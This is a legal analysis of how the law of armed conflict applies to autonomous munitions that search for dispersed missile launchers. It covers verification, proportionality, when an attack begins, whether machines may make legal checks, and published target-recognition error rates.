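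Suppose analysts put the chance that the shape is a launcher at 60 per cent. That satisfies Norway's wording, but a 60 per cent chance is hard to describe as reasonable certainty, and a 40 per cent chance that the shape is a lorry looks like substantial doubt. Two allies applying different standards could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same picture.

Sari considers it misguided to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a mistake would create. This fits how commanders reason. A 60 per cent chance that an object is a launcher might be enough if the launcher seems about to fire at a city and the only other possibility is an empty lorry on an empty road. It would not be enough if the object might instead be a bus. However, a sliding standard is hard to write down in advance, and an attacker who sends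 a searching munition has to specify some standard before launch.

### Civilian harm at each new location

Proportionality compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. Sari argues that an attacker cannot work out either one without knowing the nature, function, location and immediate surroundings of the actual target. So once eight launchers have driven to eight places, the attacker needs a new assessment for each launcher.

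Moving can also make a target easier to attack lawfully, as when a launcher leaves a village for an empty moor. But the attacker can't tell from the 06:00 estimate whether a move has made a lawful attack easier or harder, and so has to check again.

Staff have to weigh the expected civilian deaths for each launcher separately. Suppose seven launchers end up in open country, where staff expect no civilian casualties, and the eighth stops beside a clinic, where they expect twelve deaths. The munitions strike one vehicle at a time, so the attacker can spare the eighth launcher without reducing what the other seven strikes achieve. The twelve deaths therefore have to be weighed against the advantage of destroying that one vehicle, including whatever it adds to the loss of the other seven. Averaging the deaths across all eight gives 1.5 per launcher, which might look acceptable for the destruction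 of a whole missile battery. Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared when they joined the Protocol that they measure military advantage by the attack as a whole. These declarations allow a commander to count the value of putting the entire battery out of action, but they don't justify averaging the deaths.

In scenario AIR-303, Persi Paoli and colleagues describe armour and mobile artillery spread over 30 to 40 km of a border region with inhabited villages. One possible task for an autonomous weapon there is to track units as they disperse and attack them when they are exposed. The listed risks include losing track of them behind terrain, and in the adverse variation the units move rapidly into protected terrain or civilian structures. One accompanying question is what could ensure that the proportionality assessment is still valid immediately before "each strike".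 The compendium takes no position on the law, so this wording is weak evidence of what the law requires. But once the targets have separated, it is natural to ask about each strike, and a single assessment for the whole sector would not answer that question.

Dispersal can also give the attacker a new choice. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several military objectives for a similar military advantage must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. While the eight launchers stood together, it made little difference which one a munition hit first. If five munitions now face eight scattered launchers of equal military value, the attacker should send them against the five furthest from civilians, as far as that choice is possible. A munition programmed to dive on the first match it finds doesn't compare the danger to civilians at each launcher.

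Another rule applies if the vehicles scatter into a town. Article 51(5)(a) forbids a bombardment that treats "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as one objective, so the commander cannot respond by firing rockets across the whole district. Munitions that each attack one launcher don't normally breach this rule, even if they were all launched on a single order, because the rule concerns how the bombardment treats the objectives, not how many of them the order covers. They could breach it if each warhead covered an area wide enough to include two launchers and the houses between them.

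The Protocol does not define "clearly separated" in metres. At the negotiating conference the United States took the phrase to mean a significant distance, at least enough for forces to attack the objectives separately. With precise munitions that distance can be short, so launchers dispersed through a town will usually be clearly separated. In open country Article 51(5)(a) does not apply, however far apart the launchers are.

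### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Unlike the duty to verify, this duty is not expressly limited to those who plan or decide on the attack. According to the ICRC's commentary on the 1973 draft, which Sari cites, the drafters dealt separately with the people who launch an attack because the planners' observations may have been partly wrong and the circumstances may have changed profoundly in the meantime.

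Suspending an attack can be enough to comply with the law. A munition that is still circling could keep circling until the launcher drives away from the clinic. Once the munition is in the last seconds of its dive, it may be too late for anyone to stop the strike.

Little will become apparent to a commander who isn't watching. That doesn't make ignorance a way out, because the duty to verify comes first. If a drone could keep the launcher in view, or the munition could send back pictures, an attacker who chooses to do without them needs a good reason. (Whether the munition itself may carry out such a check is a separate dispute.)

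Article 57(2)(b) does not require anyone to stop an attack on a lawful target just because that target isn't the approved one, though an order may well require it.

### Crews who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight".

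Driving away does not count as surrender, so a crew that disperses to keep fighting, or simply retreats, remains a lawful target. It stops being one if it surrenders, for example by stopping, climbing down and raising its hands. The ICRC points out that people's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike, which makes attacks on them especially hard to assess in advance. A target profile for a launcher is little help in detecting a surrender, because the vehicle looks the same before and after its crew gives up.

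The abandoned launcher is still a military objective, and the attacker may destroy it once the crew is clear. The Protocol's proportionality formula counts only civilians and civilian objects, so on a literal reading it leaves out the deaths of surrendering soldiers who are still next to the launcher. In a scenario about an assault on trenches, however, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether a weapon can confirm that the assessment of incidental harm is still valid given "the need to account for" people who are out of the fight. In asking this, they assume that harm to these people counts. The safer course is to hold fire until the crew has moved away, because a munition aimed at the launcher could also kill people standing three metres from it.

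### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are among the states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and their belief that the law requires it, binds them all the same. The usual reference is the ICRC's study *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, which Sari cites for the duty to verify. The study lists nearly all the rules that matter here:

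| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Customary law study |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Rule 16 |
| Do not cause excessive harm to civilians | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Rules 14 and 18 |
| Choose the objective that endangers civilians least | Article 57(3) | Rule 21 |
| Do not bombard separate objectives in a populated area as one | Article 51(5)(a) | Rule 13 |
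| Cancel or suspend the attack | Article 57(2)(b) | Rule 19 |
| Do not attack people who surrender or are defenceless through wounds | Article 41 | Rule 47 |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | No separate rule |

The study is strong evidence of custom, but it isn't a treaty, and the US government criticised its methods in 2006. Its wording also differs from the Protocol's in places. Rule 19 requires parties to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, whereas Article 57(2)(b) doesn't limit the duty to what is feasible.

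The presumption in case of doubt is the least settled of these rules. The United States long denied that the presumption was customary law. In July 2023 it revised its manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings American policy close to the Protocol's rule, though the United States does not accept the Protocol as law.

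### The four finds at 06:40

Most of the verification of the **tracked member** still holds, because the drone has kept the vehicle in view. The attacker must still check where the vehicle is now and who is around it, and must call off the strike if something there has made it unlawful. The same drone can probably supply this information, so it is hard to argue that the check wasn't feasible.

The refound member and the newcomer are in the same legal position and differ only in whether the commander's approval covered them. For each, the attacker must establish that the vehicle is a launcher in enemy hands, resolve any serious doubt that it might be something else, and assess the harm to civilians at that spot. Either vehicle is a lawful target if it passes these checks.

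A newcomer may therefore be a lawful target even though nobody approved it, but the attacker must still carry out the checks. Nobody had looked at its surroundings by 06:00, so the attacker has no earlier assessment to rely on. An attacker who lets a munition hit the newcomer without making any feasible check has breached Article 57, even if no civilian was within 5 km.

The authority to attack in AIR-303 extends to positively identified military objectives and combatants associated with the enemy's forward-deployed forces in a defined sector, so it covers some newcomers. The attacker would still need to make all the legal checks.

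The **approved vehicle in changed circumstances** is the reverse of the newcomer, because the approval covers the vehicle but the strike may be illegal. The launcher is still a military objective beside the occupied clinic, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm to patients and staff against the value of destroying it, even if the enemy broke the law by parking there to shield it. If the crew is surrendering, the attacker may not target them. If friendly troops captured the launcher at 06:30, it is no longer an enemy military objective, even though it still matches the target profile and is on the approved list.

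## Can those checks be made before launch or left to the machine?

Nobody will look at a launcher at 06:40 before a munition dives on it. Unless the munition can refer the decision to a person, the legally required checks on that vehicle must be made by people beforehand or by the munition itself. Lawyers disagree about which of these the law allows, partly because they disagree about what counts as an "attack". The duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and call off strikes all apply to attacks.

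### One attack or eight?

Under Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the adversary, offensive or defensive, is an attack. The article doesn't define when an attack begins or how to count the attacks that follow from one order. This seldom matters with a rifle, because aiming, firing and hitting take a few seconds, but an autonomous munition can take minutes or hours to go from launch to impact.

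Suppose the crew launches eight munitions at 06:32, and from then on they need no human input. The attack might begin at that moment, which the ICRC calls activation. It might instead begin when a munition selects a vehicle, or when it releases force against that vehicle. (The US Army lawyer Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), finds much the same three candidates for the word "engage" in definitions of autonomous weapons. Like most commentators, he takes it to mean the application of force.)

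| When an attack begins | Attacks in the example | What the crew does at 06:32 |
|---|---|---|
| At activation, with the whole operation counted once | One | Begins a single attack that will include eight strikes |
| At activation, with each target counted separately | Eight, all from 06:32 | Begins eight attacks on vehicles that nobody has yet picked out |
| At selection | Up to eight, from 06:40 onwards | Prepares attacks that will begin without a person present |
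| At release of force | Up to eight, each slightly later | The same |

There has to be a limit on what counts as one attack. Otherwise, staff might think that one check is enough for a whole operation, and munitions that circled for a week could hit launcher after launcher as part of the same attack. The ICRC accepts that several strikes can form one attack if the attack is finite, with defined limits, and the strikes are related, for instance because together they destroy one composite military objective. Its example is a set of loitering munitions sent against the radars of an air-defence system. The eight launchers of one battery would fit that description, but a launcher that joined them from another battery might not. In that case, the attacker couldn't justify hitting it by pointing to the value of destroying the first battery.

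The ICRC counts a separate attack for each target and treats all eight as starting at 06:32. One approval can still authorise them all, because the Protocol doesn't require a signature for each attack. But the checks behind that approval must hold for each of the eight attacks, even though their locations and targets are still unknown.

If attacks begin at selection or at release, the approval comes before all of them. The commander and the crew still have duties as planners, but they cannot treat the checks as complete. The difference between the two starting points matters only if a munition picks a vehicle and then waits, for example by following launcher 5 for ten minutes until it leaves the clinic. Even then, the attacker has to watch for civilians throughout.

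There is no agreement on when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Under one test, it begins when someone comes into direct danger. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), researchers at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI cited by Sari, think this could be at activation, when the weapon identifies a potential target, or when it selects one. Comparisons with mines also support different answers. The ICRC notes that under a 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when someone lays the mine, which favours activation as the starting point. Mauri (2022), also cited by Sari, concludes from Article 49 and the commentary on mine-laying that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target.

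The ICRC also chooses activation as the start of the attack because, in its view, people must make the legal assessments and have no later opportunity to do so. Its view of when an attack begins therefore depends partly on its view of what people may delegate. Someone who thinks a machine may do some of the checking need not date the attack from 06:32. According to Sari, Kwik (2024) attributes much of the disagreement over the legality of autonomy to different ideas of what one attack includes. Kwik finds that autonomous systems are essentially ruled out under the narrowest idea, which treats every firing as a separate attack. That conclusion follows only if a person must also assess each attack as it begins.

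### Assessing every possible strike before activation

The ICRC's argument has five steps:

1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people cannot delegate the determination and remain accountable for it.
2. After activation, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention.
3. People must therefore make their legal assessments before activation.
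4. At that point the user doesn't know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where.
5. The user must therefore ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole period in which the weapon is active.

Because the conclusion covers every possible strike, one foreseeable bad case is enough to rule it out. If a launcher might well park at an occupied clinic in the search area, and the munition would attack the launcher there, the crew cannot say at 06:32 that every strike would be proportionate, even though the other seven launchers will probably be in open country. The crew may ignore only changes that it couldn't reasonably foresee.

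The limits on time and area follow from this. If a drone fixes a launcher's position at 06:32 and then loses it, the launcher, moving at 30 km/h, can be up to 4 km away by 06:40, somewhere in a circle of about 50 km². If the last fix dates from 06:10, the circle grows to about 700 km², so a delay nearly four times as long gives an area fourteen times as large. The crew has to know what could be in all of it. Staff might manage that for 50 km² of moorland but would struggle with 700 km² of villages and roads.

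The type of target also has to be limited, because the user can assess a target in advance only if its legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. A launcher usually remains a military objective, but a civilian lorry that the enemy has borrowed to carry soldiers stops being one when that use ends, even though its outline stays the same. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature. It would also classify a launch as an unlawful, indiscriminate attack if the crew could reasonably expect timber lorries in the area to trigger strikes, even if the munitions hit only launchers by luck. The same applies if the crew has no idea what besides a launcher could trigger them.

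The number of strikes also matters, because each strike can change the value of the next. Ford imagines three enemy battalions of 58 tanks each, with an autonomous weapon assigned to each battalion. As tanks are destroyed, every surviving tank becomes more important, including those in battalions assigned to other weapons, so a fixed value for each tank would soon be out of date. One of Ford's remedies is to restrict the weapon's task, for example to destroying five tanks and returning. With launchers, the value could also fall. Once the battery has lost too many vehicles to operate, destroying another may achieve little, and the civilian harm that seemed acceptable for launcher 2 may be excessive for launcher 8.

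Existing weapons give some support to the ICRC's emphasis on surroundings, because where and how a weapon is used can make up for its inability to distinguish targets. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares the anti-personnel mine with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles. Neither can tell a lawful target from a civilian in the way a soldier can. Most states have banned the mine. The Phalanx causes little controversy because hardly anything except a missile approaches a warship so fast and so low over the sea.

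In the running example, a crew could meet the ICRC's standard if fresh drone pictures showed the launchers on an empty moor and the munitions would shut down after ten minutes. It could hardly meet that standard if it sent munitions to search a populated district on the basis of the 06:00 package. Amoroso (2020), whom Sari also cites, similarly thinks planners can settle proportionality in advance only for weapons that cannot loiter and are on deliberate targeting missions. That might cover a direct flight to the original box at 06:02, but not a search at 06:40.

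An advance assessment doesn't end the user's duties. The ICRC says attackers must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given beforehand are not enough on their own. An attacker also can't choose an autonomous weapon and then use the lack of time to intervene as an excuse. If the crew could have used a remotely piloted drone, with a person watching until impact, and that would have reduced the danger to civilians, the law may have required them to use the drone.

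### What nobody can check before there is a particular target

Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the object about to be struck, and there is no such object yet at activation. At 06:32 the crew can establish that launchers of this model are military objectives, choose the profile, and decide how close a match must be, but it cannot confirm that the shape a sensor will detect at 06:43 is a launcher. In Sari's view, that part of the duty remains unfulfilled when the munition is in the air, and the munition has to complete it if people have left the selection to the munition.

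He gives the weapon only part of the duty. In his account of the Harpy, people complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding which radars count as hostile. The weapon gathers some of the information, checks for a match with those radars and confirms the individual emitter. A munition that recognises launchers by outline and heat would take on more of the duty, because these features are only proxies for the legally relevant fact. If it could also change its own target profile after activation, it might begin to alter the characterisation people had made.

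Sari thinks anyone who forbids all delegation must therefore either conclude that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful or drop the rule that people may never delegate a legal assessment. The first conclusion follows if people must complete every legal determination before activation, because nobody can complete this one by then. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion. Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, because comparing a sensor reading with a profile to a required level of confidence is already part of verification.

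The ICRC could answer that the crew makes a conditional judgement at 06:32 that an attack on a launcher of this model will be lawful if the launcher is in this area before 06:50. The munition then checks only whether the condition holds, which the ICRC could call a technical task and Sari would call part of legal verification. For a strike on the empty moor, this is mostly a dispute about words, since in both accounts people set the legal rule and a machine matches an object to it.

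The ICRC's approach and Sari's differ when the conditional judgement cannot cover every likely case. Suppose some launchers will probably stop near houses. Under the ICRC's approach, the crew must either narrow the area or not launch the munitions. Under Sari's, the crew may launch if a person or machine can reliably make the remaining checks once a launcher comes into view.

According to Sari, people must take part in verifying a target, other things being equal, if they can feasibly do so and with greater confidence than a machine check would give. He allows an exception where human involvement would take so long that the military benefit would be lost. For example, if a launcher is three minutes from firing and a human check takes four, the attacker could rely on a munition that verifies targets well enough. The exception would not apply if the launcher were parked and a drone were sending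 clear pictures of it.

### Three ways to weigh civilian harm

Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is an actual target, so somebody or something has to apply it after activation. He describes three options.

One option is to have a person approve each strike. At 06:43 the munition sends its pictures and position to an officer, who sees the clinic beside launcher 5 and withholds permission. This protects the patients best, and the officer can also ask whether the vehicle is one of the eight. But it takes time and requires a working link to the munition. If one officer spends two minutes on each of eight vehicles, the last decision comes after sixteen minutes, and a moving launcher covers a kilometre during a single check. Ford also points out that heavy human involvement may mean the weapon is no longer autonomous. Requiring an officer to confirm each strike in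 effect gives up the autonomy that caused the legal problem.

One option is to automate the proportionality assessment. Ford thinks computers are well suited to estimating civilian harm because they can combine data on warheads, building strength and past civilian presence. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on what else is happening. For example, an unarmed bridging vehicle usually has little military value, but it has a great deal when hundreds of enemy vehicles need it to cross a river. A munition would need updates about the rest of the battle, or enough contact with other munitions to track how many launchers are left. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and thinks present AI systems cannot make the value judgements it requires.

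A commander could instead set a ceiling before launch, such as no strike expected to kill more than two civilians. That is easy to program, but a strike within the ceiling could still be unlawful. Two civilian deaths may be excessive when the target is a launcher that can no longer fire, yet the munition would still attack.

The munition could be programmed to **disengage when civilians may be at risk**, breaking off whenever it detects a person or a civilian building within a set distance. This takes less sophisticated software because it doesn't require comparing civilian harm with the value of destroying a launcher. But it makes the munition less useful, since an enemy who learns of the rule can park beside houses. Sari adds that avoiding all damage to civilian property is harder than avoiding harm to people, and an attacker who applied the rule strictly might have to spare a launcher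 next to a farmer's fence. An overhead camera also can't see patients inside the clinic, so the munition would have to react to the building itself or carry a map that marks it.

This third option is close to the ICRC's position, but the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present. A munition that disengages enters those places and aborts if it detects civilians near the target, so it may still strike near someone its sensor misses. The ICRC says that such technical features do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions, so a crew couldn't launch into a populated district merely because its munitions had an abort function.

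### Whether a machine may make a legal determination

According to Sari, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* that autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC avoids. Their reasoning is that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion, which automated systems cannot do. In the example, discretion would allow someone to hold fire for a reason nobody had foreseen at 06:32, such as the crew of launcher 5 stopping to load injured villagers into the cab. A person watching would probably wait, but a munition with no instruction for that case would carry on.

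This objection is strong where unforeseen cases are likely, but weaker on an empty moor, where none is expected. Applied without exceptions, it would also rule out the Phalanx, which more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from lawful targets limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This only partly answers the objection, because discretion also matters in weighing civilian harm.

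Other lawyers do not go as far as calling the weapons unlawful but insist that legal duties belong to people. The legal scholar Lewis considers that international law essentially presupposes that humans, not artificial agents, act under it. That view is compatible with letting software perform a check, as long as a person answers for the result. Moyes (2016), whom Sari quotes, rejects this, describing programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives without human legal judgement on the specific objective as "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

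The opposite view is that Article 57 prescribes what attackers must achieve, but not who or what must carry out each step. Sari cites the military lawyer William Boothby, who calls the provision "agnostic" on this point, and McFarland (2020), who finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software carry out the steps of targeting. Sari adds that the French text of the article, unlike the English, is not confined to natural persons. The French wording is thin support, since the drafters could have had a headquarters or a state in mind and had no reason in 1977 to think of target-recognition software.

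The rules on doubt are a better test. Copeland (2025), also cited by Sari, argues that words such as "doubt" assume human thought, so a state may require people to perform or directly control those checks. Sari replies that a machine applies the rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that the remaining question is whether the level is right. In the example, a munition might abort below a 90 per cent match. This works only if the score measures the right thing. A heated decoy built to resemble a launcher could score 99 per cent, and a person who had heard that the enemy was using decoys would have a doubt that the score did not reflect.

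Corn would judge the weapon by its results. Commanders can never be sure that a soldier will obey the law under fire, but training and supervision give them enough confidence to send the soldier out. Corn would allow forces to field an autonomous weapon only once tests give commanders at least similar confidence in it. Under that approach, the test for the munition is how often it would hit a timber lorry or fire beside the clinic, compared with a trained crew in the same conditions.

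Some of this disagreement comes from vocabulary. The military-law society ISMLLW (2025) published slides about Boothby's book *AI Warfare and the Law* that flag "determine" as a word that makes software sound like a person. Machines can already determine that something is a launcher if that means producing a match, but not if it means taking legal responsibility for the conclusion. The GGE's draft of June 2026 has a similar ambiguity. It calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari thinks could mean either that a person must make each assessment or that a person must be accountable for it.

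Boothby's practical conclusions are stricter than his reading of Article 57 suggests. In a 2013 passage that Ford quotes, he writes that the people who send out an autonomous weapon have "decided upon" its attacks, and must satisfy themselves beforehand that the choices open to it comply with the duty to verify. This is close to the ICRC's demand. Sari also cites his view that such weapons are unlikely to comply for the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. If a crewed mission can verify the target when an autonomous one can't, Boothby would require the crewed mission.

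### Where the answers differ

The table applies the four positions to three versions of the 06:40 search. In each version, the munitions reliably recognise this model of launcher. The entries are inferences from the lawyers' general arguments, since none of these lawyers discusses the example.

| Position | Empty moor, fresh positions, ten-minute limit | District with villages, no link, munition aborts near buildings | Same district, but an officer sees and confirms each strike |
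|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Lawful if the crew has assessed all foreseeable strikes | Very hard to justify | Lawful if the officer's checks are sound |
| Sari | Lawful; the munition completes the verification | Lawful if the aborts are reliable and human checks are not feasible | Lawful if the officer's checks are sound |
| Lieblich and Benvenisti | Unlawful | Unlawful | The objection falls away, because a person exercises discretion |
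| Boothby and McFarland | Lawful | Open in principle, doubtful with present technology | Lawful if the officer's checks are sound |

Only the argument from discretion rules out the strike on the moor. The ICRC and Sari would both permit it, though for different reasons. Their disagreement changes the outcome only in the populated district with no link, and even there a present-day munition might not meet Sari's demanding conditions.

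A munition can complete every legal check and still hit a newcomer that the approval didn't cover, because Sari requires it to confirm, at a minimum, that the object belongs to the programmed category.

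## How sure can anyone be that a unit found later is one that was approved?

The munition recognises launchers only by type, so the chance that it hits one of the eight approved launchers depends on what else is in the area it searches. All the numbers in the running example are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### How the search area grows

The launchers have so far been driving at 30 km/h, but an attacker who has lost them has to allow for faster driving on good roads. At 40 km/h, a launcher could travel 20 km between 06:10 and 06:40. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,257 km² (π × 20²), while the approved box covers 4 km².

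The radius grows in proportion to the time and the speed, so the area grows with the square of each. The extra 10 km/h enlarges the circle from about 700 km² to 1,257 km². The circle is an upper limit, since launchers can't cross lakes and seldom drive in a straight line. Staff who know the road network can rule out much of the circle, but most of the civilian lorries are on the roads that remain.

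A launcher can be hard to catch even when it has just revealed its position. According to an Atlantic Council paper on missile defence, Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and coalition forces observed 42 launches. Aircraft got close enough to release weapons in eight cases, but no launcher was confirmed destroyed. Sensors have improved greatly since, so these figures are better evidence of how fast a launcher can disappear than of what an attacker could achieve today.

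### What the munition would find

Suppose the munition's software recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers. At 06:00 the box holds the eight approved launchers and ten lorries. By 06:40 the search area is the whole circle, which adds 12 other enemy launchers and 2,000 lorries. The table gives the expected number of matches if the munition examines every vehicle once.

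| Search | Approved launchers | Newcomers | Lorries | Matches that are launchers | Matches that are approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 1% error on lorries | 7.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 99% | 99% |
| Circle, 1% error | 7.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 49% | 19% |
| Circle, 0.1% error | 7.6 | 11.4 | 2.0 | 90% | 36% |
| Circle, perfect recognition | 8 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

The first two rows use the same software. It rarely mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but with 2,010 lorries it does so about 20 times. Fewer than half the matches are then launchers of any kind, so a match would fail even Norway's "more likely than not" standard for a lawful target.

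Better recognition of a type doesn't establish that a vehicle belongs to the approved group. Cutting the error rate to a tenth removes most of the lorries from the matches. Nine in ten matches are then launchers, but only just over a third are approved ones. Perfect recognition would raise that share only to 40 per cent, because eight of the 20 launchers in the circle are approved.

Suppose there are A approved launchers, N newcomers and L lorries, and the software has a detection rate d and an error rate f. The approved share of matches is then dA ÷ (dA + dN + fL). Improving the software shrinks fL but does not remove the newcomers counted in dN.

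If the other launchers and lorries are equally dense everywhere, the approved share falls as follows, with the original 1 per cent error rate:

| Minutes since the launchers were last seen | Radius | Area | Matches that are approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 89% |
| 10 | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 68% |
| 20 | 13.3 km | 559 km² | 35% |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 19% |

A launcher's type is enough to identify it as one of the approved group when there are no other launchers nearby. If intelligence shows that this battery has the only launchers of its model within 20 km, any such launcher in the circle must be one of the eight. The munition then only has to distinguish launchers from lorries, and at the 0.1 per cent error rate 79 per cent of its matches would be approved vehicles. But somebody has to establish that there are no other launchers in the circle and that none enter it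 before the strike, which is far easier for 35 km² than for 1,257 km².

These figures also rest on several assumptions:

- **The munition judges each vehicle once.** If it looks at a lorry ten times and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.
- **It is equally likely to reach any match first.** A munition that starts with the most likely escape roads might do better.
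- **All eight approved launchers are visible.** Each one that hides in a barn lowers the approved share.
- **The error rates from testing still apply in the new surroundings.** This is the least safe of the four.

### What a target profile encodes

A target profile usually describes a type of thing. As Richard Moyes explains in a 2019 discussion paper for the British organisation Article 36, designers pick characteristics of that type that a sensor can measure, and set the conditions under which the weapon will strike. An anti-personnel mine may have the profile "weight greater than 10 kg", which fits enemy soldiers but also civilians and many animals.

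The things that match the target profile therefore only partly overlap with the things a commander wants to hit. A narrow profile misses real targets when their appearance varies, and a crude one matches more things that nobody meant to attack. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If it strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

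A target profile can sometimes describe one particular vehicle or ship. Article 36 mentions systems programmed with the acoustic signatures of particular enemy ships, which few other objects would match. This requires a feature that differs from one vehicle to the next and was recorded in advance.

When software learns its target profile from example images, the commander also may not know which features trigger a match. Some of those features may not belong to the vehicle.

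### Recognition in new surroundings

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether a network could still recognise vehicles in new surroundings. The study used synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground in any weather, by day or night. Shaya trained the network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory site, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent in the new scenes. Accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent when Shaya blanked out everything but a square around the vehicle, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors.

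In an older set of images of ten military vehicles, the network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time after Shaya blanked it out and left only a thin frame of ground, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

This is one author's preprint, and naming 40 types is harder than telling launchers from lorries, so 22.8 per cent is not an estimate of how a munition would perform. But the eight launchers' surroundings also change when they leave the box. A 95 per cent detection rate measured on open ground may be a poor guide to how reliably the same launcher would be detected in a factory yard.

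Shaya also changed the radar's downward viewing angle. The training set included images from the new angle for 30 vehicle types, but for the other ten it had only images taken 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time and labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30. When the reference library has a gap, the network thus tends to mislabel the vehicle as one of the types the library covers, without warning of the gap. Shaya suggests passing an image to an analyst when the library has nothing from a similar angle, but a munition without a communications link would have to abort instead.

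**Camouflage** also lowers the scores. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses vehicles, mislabels them or misplaces them in the picture. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 real pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. The pictures were mostly ground-level close-ups with the vehicle clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar models apart. A munition overhead might also fail to detect the vehicle at all.

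The effects of rain and partial cover have been less predictable. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested a general-purpose image model on 18 classes of military vehicle. It classified 81 per cent of clear pictures correctly. When about 80 per cent of the picture was covered, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points with broad vertical bars but by 60.2 points with simulated rain streaks. They also found that extra training can help far less in bad weather than in good. One method raised another model's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88 per cent, but their robustness figures imply that its average accuracy across all levels of simulated snow rose only from roughly 30 to 32 per cent.

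In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) took the general-purpose model that had scored 81 per cent and tested it on 289 images of vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine. It got 81 per cent right in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third, depending on the video quality. An average of the three would overstate the model's accuracy for anyone relying on footage like the third video.

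### What outsiders cannot check

None of these studies tests a munition in service, and much of the best test data is not public. The European STORE project recorded tanks, howitzers and other vehicles in France and Norway with drones and ground cameras, but only its partners may use the recordings. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from this collection. The best reached an average precision of about 30 out of 100. On a stricter version of the measure, none exceeded 10 for small objects seen from the air.

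These detectors had no training on the STORE images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, so a purpose-built military system should do better. But their test was easier than the munition's task, because they merged all vehicles into one class. A detector that found a vehicle was scored as correct even if it could not tell a tank from a van.

There is even less published evidence on decoys. The closest recent work, *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), is about boats. It checks whether a vessel moves like the type it appears to be, in order to detect disguised uncrewed vessels. Its trained detector and motion models are not public. A similar check on land might expose a dummy launcher that never moves, though a real launcher can also stay parked for hours. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a heated dummy launcher is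 mistaken for a real one, so the example's 1 per cent error rate does not account for decoys.

### Unbroken tracking

Continuous tracking can establish that a launcher belongs to the approved group even if all launchers look identical. But if eight vehicles drive off in different directions, tracking them may take a drone for each, and a single drone may not be able to follow its vehicle the whole time.

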